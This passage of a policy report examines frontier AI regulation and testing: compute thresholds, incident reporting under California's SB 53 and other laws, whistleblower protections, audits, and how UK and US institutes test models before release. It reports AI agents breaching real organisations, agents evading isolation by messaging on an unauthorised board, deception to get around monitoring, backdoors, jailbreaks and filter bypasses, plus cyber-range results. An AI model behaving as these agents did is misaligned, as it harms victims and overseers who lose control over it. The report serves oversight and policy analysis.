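That is almost ten times the EU's threshold and 4 per cent short of California's. If this is the company's largest model, the company has to notify the Commission but does not have to give California a transparency report or an incident report. Training the model on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over California's threshold, and so would using the same amount of computation for fine-tuning, which SB 53 also counts.

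A company near the threshold can therefore stop just below it, and only the company has the records that would show whether it did. The California Legislature seems to have foreseen this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and, among other things, aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

A more serious problem is that training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less of it than GPT-4.5, a weaker model OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had gained more capability from the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason through problems, so it did not need such a large initial run. A legal threshold set between the two amounts of compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

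Models that trail the leaders can also fall below the thresholds. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's abilities with an estimated eleventh of the computation. Even if GPT-5 had used exactly 10^26 operations, California's threshold, Kimi K2.5 would have used about 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too. The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, so an ability that takes 10^26 operations today could take 10^25 in about two years or less. A fixed threshold will then still cover the leading models, but it will miss later models with the abilities that had caused alarm in the leaders a short time before.

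The threshold remains useful as a first filter because a company can easily calculate 6ND. A capability test would measure danger better, but someone would have to run it before anyone knew whether the law applied. Missing a small, dangerous model is also worse than requiring some needless paperwork for a large, weak one. That favours a low threshold, as in the EU, where the Commission can also designate models below it. The California Legislature chose a high threshold to spare smaller companies, but acknowledged in the act that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

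### A register of models

McKernon and colleagues proposed a national register of AI models. Each entry would record the model's size, its training compute, the amount and sources of its training data, the hardware, the security measures, the results of the developer's own evaluations, and how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and could keep full entries for only the most capable models in each family.

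Chemical regulation is a precedent for these reports. Under the EU's REACH rules, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance in a year must register it with safety data. Like the FLOP threshold, the one-tonne threshold measures quantity rather than danger, but it helps the regulator decide where to look. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise keeps a register of products that contain nuclear material, which includes their design and the limits on their use.

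A register would make it easier to compare companies and years than it is when each company publishes a long document in its own format. McKernon and colleagues would enforce it mainly through customers. A bank or hospital would have to verify that the developer had registered a frontier model before using it, so developers of unregistered models would lose business even before a court ruled. They would also set fines as a percentage of turnover.

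None of the three states has gone this far. New York's large developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees to cover the new office's costs, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, but that is closer to a register of companies. The EU's notifications come nearer, because the Commission must publish a list of the models above its threshold. Illinois's act requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form, so that others can check claims more easily.

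### What counts as an incident

When Newsom signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) described critical incidents as events "such as cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems". The statute is much narrower. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- access to the model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, without permission, where somebody dies or suffers injury as a result
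- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under the first item of California's definition, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a reportable incident if nobody is hurt. If an agent breaks into a company's servers and does $900 million of damage, that is not reportable either, unless the agent also deceived its developer or injured someone. New York and Illinois have a stricter deadline than California, at 72 hours, but they use the same short list of reportable events.

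The deception item is the only one that does not require harm. It comes closest to what safety engineers call a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report near misses in general and to record each incident's causes, the people or organisations involved and the response. They pointed out that the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI set up and which holds more than 2,000 reports of harm, leaves out near misses. Such reporting is long established in aviation, which they took as a model.

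The EU's broader definition includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". The first report is due two days after the company learns of its model's part in a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

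### Four incidents from 2026

In 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations on several occasions, and some of the attacks took months to come out. The delay has two parts:

**delay = time to notice + time to report**

A statutory deadline limits only how long a developer can take to report. In three of the four cases below, the known dates give only a range for when the developer noticed the incident.

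| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Between 18 June and 10 September | Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | From April | Between April and 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months from the first |
| Breaches by Google's Gemini | May | Between May and September | Confirmed in September | 3 to 5 months |
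| Attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July | 3 days from the end of the attack |

If the incidents had qualified as reportable, the effect of a deadline would have depended on when OpenAI noticed the intrusion into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If it noticed on the day of the intrusion, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 21 June and a 15-day deadline by 3 July. If it noticed on 8 September, neither would have made a difference. The 15-day deadline would have required an earlier report only if OpenAI knew before 26 August, and the 72-hour deadline only if it knew before 7 September.

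The Australian government would not necessarily have learned more, because the report would have gone to an office in Sacramento. SB 53 lets that office pass incident reports to Californian and federal bodies but does not mention foreign governments or victims. Under New York's more flexible act, the state's office may share reports with other governmental entities at its discretion.

Anthropic's breaches suggest that noticing an incident can be harder than reporting it. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of the company's models got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Staff who believed that a test was sealed off from the internet had little reason to look for victims outside it. If the company worked out what had happened in the last days of July, even the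 72-hour deadline would not have brought the news out sooner. A duty to log such tests and review the logs promptly might have.

For Gemini, the range is even wider. If Google knew in May, a 15-day deadline would have produced a report by mid-June, about three months before confirmation, but if the company found out only in September, the deadline would have made no meaningful difference.

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). No reporting deadline could have given an earlier warning of the attack, but a government could have learned sooner who was behind it. Under New York's rule, OpenAI's conclusion of 20 July looks like a reasonable belief, and a report would have been due on 23 July. California's rule would have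 given OpenAI until 4 August, or later if "discovering" means being certain.

All of this assumes that a law applied, and probably none did. The New York and Illinois acts were not yet in force. SB 53 was, but its threshold was probably too high. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that advocates of stricter rules wanted a lower threshold so that it would cover these hackings. The Hugging Face attack is the most likely to qualify. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, which could count as deception to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents were hiding nothing, or that the episode showed no greater risk of catastrophe. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits the facts best,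 but it is doubtful that European duties cover an attack on an American or Australian victim, particularly by a model that the developer has not put on the European market.

In November 2026 a panel advising Newsom recommended cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The wider definition matters more, because under today's definition a 48-hour deadline would probably not have applied in any of the four cases.

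### Employees who report

An employee may know about an incident that the company has not reported. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 1047.

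SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who files a report monthly, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. A director accused in a report does not see that report.

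An employee who sues over her dismissal must first show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to it. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover legal fees.

The act also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover an engineer on the product team who happens to see the logs, though California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of law. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists. It also excludes contractors and former employees, whom the November panel recommended including. The exclusion of contractors matters for the incidents of 2026 because outside firms do some of the testing in which such incidents happen.

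Illinois also gives whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act.

California's whistleblower protection is slightly wider than the company's duty to report. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, which the company does not have to report.

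### Trust, but verify

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing the stricter bill. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explained the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check what they say. A government may lock in bad rules if it writes detailed ones too early, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Developers' reports are supposed to provide the evidence for better choices later.

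SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to check whether a company complies, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This discourages lying, but the ban can be enforced only if someone discovers that a statement was false.

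Illinois tries to fill this gap with audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the work to be done on its premises and restrict note-taking. Under the act, the auditor assesses whether the company followed its framework and the other transparency rules, and how good its internal controls are. Morrison Foerster called these safety audits, but a company with a dangerous model could pass by following a lax framework.

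Illinois's agencies also receive less than the auditor does. Even when they ask for access to the report, they get a copy with redactions for trade secrets and security. California's November report proposed that licensed verification organisations give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, but the proposal has no legal force unless the legislature adopts it.

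Auditors' independence is hard to secure while the companies they audit choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. The panel suggested that the state might assign auditors to companies. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that Newsom had already told agencies to speed up work on a new state register of AI auditors.

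### Burden, secrecy and use

The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reported that Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53 before it passed and said they preferred uniform federal rules. Anthropic supported the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chamber of Progress, another trade association, complained that developers would have to spend significant time and resources on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms.

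The objection that the risks are hypothetical has become much less convincing since the attacks of 2026. The objection about cost is also weak for SB 53 itself, because the largest developers published safety frameworks before the law required them, and a model's ordinary documentation counts as its transparency report if it contains the required information. The American Enterprise Institute is usually wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

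Companies have a better case when they object to duplicate reporting. A single accident could require separate reports to offices in three states, on two timetables, and another to Brussels. All three states' acts offer a partial remedy by letting an agency designate an equivalent federal reporting rule, so that a developer that follows the federal rule also meets the state's requirement. There is currently no general federal reporting duty for the agencies to designate.

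The conflict between reporting and trade secrets is harder to resolve. Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so companies have less reason to write vaguely, but independent researchers can't check the reports for errors. Kolt and colleagues admitted that the development details they would reserve for government overlap with the safety information they would share more widely. For example, a method of making a model obey its instructions is a safety measure that rivals should copy, but it also helps make the product good.

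It is unclear whether the agencies can use the reports they receive. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a financial regulator. Kolt and colleagues thought that specialist cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients for reports in their fields. The state offices can forward reports, but their staff must first recognise which ones matter. Singer and colleagues listed how to sort incident reports among the decisions California must make early. Singer's co-author Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

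New York's office has an advantage because it receives fees from developers and can write detailed rules. A wider definition of incidents would make reports harder to sort everywhere. If companies had to report every time an agent left its test environment, an understaffed office might take weeks to find the serious case, and a 48-hour deadline would then achieve very little. No published record yet shows how well any of the state offices copes. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

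## How a government test before release is run

Officials who want to check a developer's report, or look for abilities the company did not test for, have to test the model themselves. UK AISI and CAISI, its US counterpart, both do this under voluntary agreements with the companies.

### The agreements

CAISI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. These were memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Tech Monitor reported that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that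 CAISI has since renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about weapons or hostile groups. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from across government. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so CAISI can only suggest repairs.

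The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the institute, leading companies agreed to government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and by early 2024 it had tested a model before its release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. After agreeing in April 2024 to make their testing compatible, the UK and American institutes ran several joint exercises, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

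Britain cannot force a company to take part. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stressed that the institute relies on developers' goodwill. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A month earlier, the same article reported, the institute had written that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

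### Preparing before the model arrives

Testers often receive a model shortly before its release, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to do most of the work before the model arrives. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a form of preregistration, in which staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules, the planned comparisons and the kind of headline claim they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review this plan and a draft of the report before anyone connects the model. Staff leave the final prompts and settings open because they have to adapt them to the model they receive.

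The test plan starts from a risk model, which is an account of how a particular kind of person could use an AI model's ability to cause harm. If that person is a beginner, an expert's prompt would test the wrong thing, so testers may take prompts from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. Testers also need baselines, because a score of 40 per cent on a new set of chemistry questions means little without knowing how specialists, beginners and older models do on the same questions.

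Each side also has secrets to protect from the other. UK AISI gives every major company and every test a code name, and divides its staff into named groups that see only what their role requires. In return, it wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. A company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, and some questions may contain sensitive information. According to techUK (2024), the institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

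### When a model refuses

Suppose testers give a model 100 tasks, each of which asks it to break into a practice computer. It solves 20, tries and fails at another 20, and refuses the remaining 60. Its score is 20 per cent, but nobody knows how it would have done on the tasks it refused. If n is the number of tasks, s the number solved and r the number refused, then

**s/n ≤ share of tasks the model is able to solve ≤ (s + r)/n**

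Here the model's ability lies between 20 and 80 per cent, a range too wide to be useful to an official.

The developer now provides a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and it solves 55 per cent of the tasks. An ordinary customer who asks plainly gets a model that solves 20 per cent, but someone who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights may get one that solves 55 per cent. The 35-point difference depends entirely on the safeguards.

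The AI Security Institute asks for a helpful-only version of the model alongside the one the company will release, with the ability to switch the outer filters on and off. Without this access, testers have to break the safeguards before they can measure the capabilities behind them. That takes time, and if they fail, a more patient attacker might still succeed. Comparing the two versions is imperfect, however, because the helpful-only version has had different training, so its skill may differ slightly from the released model's for reasons unrelated to refusals.

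### What each level of access reveals

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the best-known case for giving testers deeper access. With black-box access a tester can send a model questions and read its answers, but cannot look inside it. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their habits influence which ones they choose, and they may misjudge why the model answered as it did.

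*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. Black-box access is AL1. Grey-box access (AL2) adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further. White-box access (AL3) gives full access to the internals.

| What the tester receives | Level | What it adds | Main drawback |
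|---|---|---|---|
| The public product, after release | None | Shows what customers get | Too late to affect the release; filters hide abilities |
| Questions and answers before release | AL1 | Finds obvious dangers and jailbreaks early | Results depend heavily on the tester's prompts |
| The model's written reasoning | AL1 | Helps to tell a refusal from a failure | The reasoning may not be faithful |
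| A version with reduced safeguards | AL1 | Shows abilities that refusals hide | A dishonest tester could misuse it |
| Output probabilities | AL2 | Measures rare answers with fewer attempts | Can reveal the model's size and design |
| Further training | AL2 | Brings out suppressed abilities | Leaked methods would help attackers |
| Parameters and internal states | AL3 | May expose hidden behaviour | Greatest risk of theft |

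Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model fails a task but its reasoning contains a correct plan followed by a decision not to carry it out, the tester knows the failure was a refusal.

Output probabilities help with rare answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. If a dangerous answer has probability p, the chance that a tester sees it in none of n attempts is

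**(1 − p)^n**

If the model gives the answer with probability p = 0.001 on each attempt, a tester who makes n = 100 attempts has a 0.999^100, or about 90%, chance of missing it. An attacker who automates 5,000 attempts would almost certainly get it. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a given answer directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. This works well for short answers, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, but less well for a long set of instructions, which a model could word in countless ways.

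Testers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, to see what a determined group could make it do. This may remove the model's refusals or bring out knowledge that its safety training had suppressed. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for models that users will be able to alter, either because the weights are public or because the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

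White-box access lets testers examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They can train a small program, called a probe, to detect patterns in these numbers that accompany deception or deliberate underperformance. They can also change the activations and see whether this brings out hidden behaviour. Such methods have uncovered behaviour that ordinary questions missed, but the evidence comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with white-box access. OpenAI's agreement of November 2026 with four outside firms, which covers source code and training data, may bring testers closer to such access.

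Testers also need documents. A list of the topics in the training data suggests which abilities to look for, and the developer's own test results can show that a tester has missed something. A company may share as little as a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI, for example, assured the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. Full reports and transcripts would let a tester see whether a model scored badly in the company's tests because it lacked an ability or because staff had made little effort to bring it out.

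Paperwork cannot replace access to the model. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find through questions and answers, even for a tester who has the entire training dataset.

The levels do not yet have a fixed meaning. Charnock and colleagues put the model's raw reasoning and the developer's standing instructions to it in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels but put both in AL2. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore leave a tester without the reasoning, so it would be better to name each item in the contract.

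Governments have sometimes had more than the basic level of access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers (the filters that screen requests and answers), classifier scores, known weaknesses and details of how the safeguards fit together. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 to outside evaluators now, because existing technical and legal protections can handle most of the extra risk.

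### Elicitation, tasks and scoring

Once they have access, testers try to get the best performance the model is capable of, which is called elicitation. They adjust the wording of their prompts and settings such as the randomness of the answers. They also build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, stores its files and lets it try again after an error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would. Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the prompts may work only for those tasks, so AISI keeps one set of tasks for refining prompts and another for the test.

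The tasks range from short questions to long projects. For chemistry and biology, testers often ask open-ended questions. Specialists write a marking scheme, another language model applies it, and testers compare the automatic marks with those of human experts. For cybersecurity, testers hide a string of text, the "flag", in a practice computer system. If the model returns the right string, it has broken in, so no one has to judge its answer.

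A pass-or-fail result gives little warning that models are close to succeeding. Suppose an attack has five stages, and three successive models complete one, three and four of them. Every model fails the full attack, but scoring each stage shows how close the latest one has come. UK AISI therefore divides hard tasks into smaller steps where it can.

Automated tests can check many things cheaply, but they do not resemble the way people use a model. UK AISI therefore also employs specialists who use the model as an attacker might. Some follow a set scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, while others start with an aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can help them achieve it. They usually try each scenario only once, so chance affects the results more than in an automated test.

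The most direct evidence comes from an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others use existing tools such as internet search. If beginners do much better with the model, it has given them real help. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills. The reliability of the conclusion depends on how closely that task matches the real one.

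Outside firms may write some of the tasks. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it produced in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A published benchmark lets several agencies make the same comparison, but an institute still needs questions that no company has seen.

### How many days testers get

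UK AISI planned its testing in three tiers, with worrying results in one tier leading to the next:

| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1 to 2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2 | Custom elicitation, new attacks, some expert testing | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 3 | Full expert testing, possibly an uplift study | Several weeks |

Outside evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before each model's release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. UK AISI was one of the testers of Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run the automated tests in tier 1, but evaluators might not finish checking and reporting the results before the release.

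The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If tier 1 takes three working days, tier 2 takes five to ten and tier 3 takes at least 15, the total is

3 + 5 + 15 = 23 to 3 + 10 + 15 = 28 working days or more.

Even the European period would therefore be too short for a model that caused concern at every stage. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

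These figures count only the days with a nearly finished model, so they can make the testers' position look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that both institutes had access at various stages of development, and the company's later work with them on Fable 5 lasted weeks. UK AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" version that resembles the final one, but it is hard to decide how close the resemblance has to be. A developer may change a model substantially in its last month, and testers would then have examined a version the public never receives.

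Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. For instance, testers who can see the model's output probabilities need fewer attempts to get a reliable figure. Extra documents help less, because testers with only a week may have no time to read them.

### From findings to repairs

After testing, the institute tells the developer what it found, ideally early enough for the developer to act before release. The two sides usually talk throughout the process. UK AISI asks for technical discussions before and during testing with the staff who know the model best, partly so it can compare its results with the developer's.

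A company can often repair a weakness in its safeguards. If testers find that a request written in code gets past a filter, the developer can retrain the filter and ask them to try again. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards for this kind of work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute's evaluations before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the tests find flaws, but it does not show how many serious ones remained.

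A dangerous ability is harder to fix than a faulty filter. The developer has to decide whether to strengthen the safeguards, restrict who gets the model or postpone its release. Some findings may also be difficult to share with the company. If a test question is based on secret intelligence, explaining the result could reveal that intelligence. UK AISI said in its early account that it was still working out how to disclose findings that touch on national security.

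The public learns less about the test results than the developer does. techUK reported that UK AISI would publish selected results but leave out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information, and did not intend to label models safe or unsafe. The institute has since explained that the science is too young to support such labels.

CAISI has become more secretive. In August 2026, about a month after it assessed GLM-5.2, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. There are good reasons to withhold instructions for getting round a filter, but they do not apply to every score or to a description of the testers' methods. When nothing is published, nobody outside government and the companies can tell whether testing was thorough or whether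 a developer acted on the results.

### Protecting the model and the questions

Developers worry that every outsider with access is another way for their work to escape. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
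- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the test

They studied private evaluators and excluded government regulators, but a public laboratory also has staff, passwords and computers that an intruder could exploit.

Some of these risks grow as the test gets better. Output probabilities make measurements more accurate, but a skilled tester can use them to work out parts of a model's architecture. A helpful-only model would help a corrupt tester carry out a real cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

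The simplest protection is to leave the model on the developer's servers. Testers send their requests through a controlled connection, which can offer some grey-box and white-box functions without handing over the parameters. A log records which files each person opened. Testers don't want the company to record their questions, so the agreement has to say exactly what the log may contain. Testers also get temporary accounts that expire when the test ends. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* notes that the industry has no standard procedure for withdrawing access, so former evaluators may keep it indefinitely.

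Testers can go to the company to see the most sensitive material. Other industries let inspectors read documents in a secure room with an escort after a background check. Charnock and colleagues suggest using these methods, along with confidentiality agreements and a rule that no single tester sees everything.

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read. Running a test inside one is meant to keep the government's questions hidden from the developer and the model's parameters hidden from the government. The developer sends in the encrypted model, the government sends in its encrypted questions, and a program that both have approved runs the test and releases only the scores. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a company prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular score without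 revealing the model.

Both techniques are still awkward to use with frontier models. Enclaves need all parties online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues expect that the tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations. An enclave also works better for a fixed list of questions than for an expert who reads each answer before deciding what to try next. For now, testing on the company's servers under a strict contract is more practical, although the government must trust the company not to watch.

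Developers are also concerned about delay. A longer test takes up more of the supervising employees' time and may push back a release. Preparing the tests in advance reduces the delay without making them less thorough. Companies can also appoint one person to deal with the testers, and both sides can start from standard terms so they don't have to negotiate from scratch for each model.

### Staff and money

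CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to La Nación. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The American sum is small for the work it has to cover. At $10 million a year, CAISI would have had roughly $17 million in the 20 months or so between its first agreements and May 2026. If it had spent all of that on 40 evaluations, each would have had a little over $400,000 for specialists in several fields, computing and secure premises.

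The Associated Press called the American center "tiny" and said it had lost staff. Its director was hired and dismissed within days in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Poor coordination with the Commerce Department had reportedly convinced the White House that it needed them closer to its decisions on AI. Some critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the center more influence and money.

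UK AISI has had more success in hiring. In its first year or so, it claimed to have built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting leading technical specialists to government for less than companies pay. Those specialists will have more to do, because in November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

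## What early tests have found and what can be forecast from them

UK AISI has repeatedly replaced its cyber tests because they became too easy for the models. It began by asking chatbots questions, then had models find a flag hidden on a practice computer, and now has them attack simulated networks. The results show how fast models have improved, and officials can use them to estimate when models will gain the next ability.

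### Attacks on simulated networks

Before April 2025 no model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each task tests a single skill, and a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. UK AISI tests this with attacks on simulated company networks. One of these is the 32-step "The Last Ones", which it later used to compare open-weight models.

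| Model | Reported | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | The Last Ones | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
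| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April it failed on Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment. The institute then received a later version, which finished both networks. A government that tests each named product once would have missed that improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones too, and the institute concluded that the gains were not limited to one company's models, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

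These networks had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. UK AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, and the designers planted no route to the target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design and found no complete way through. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks apart, still succeeded in every run they completed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

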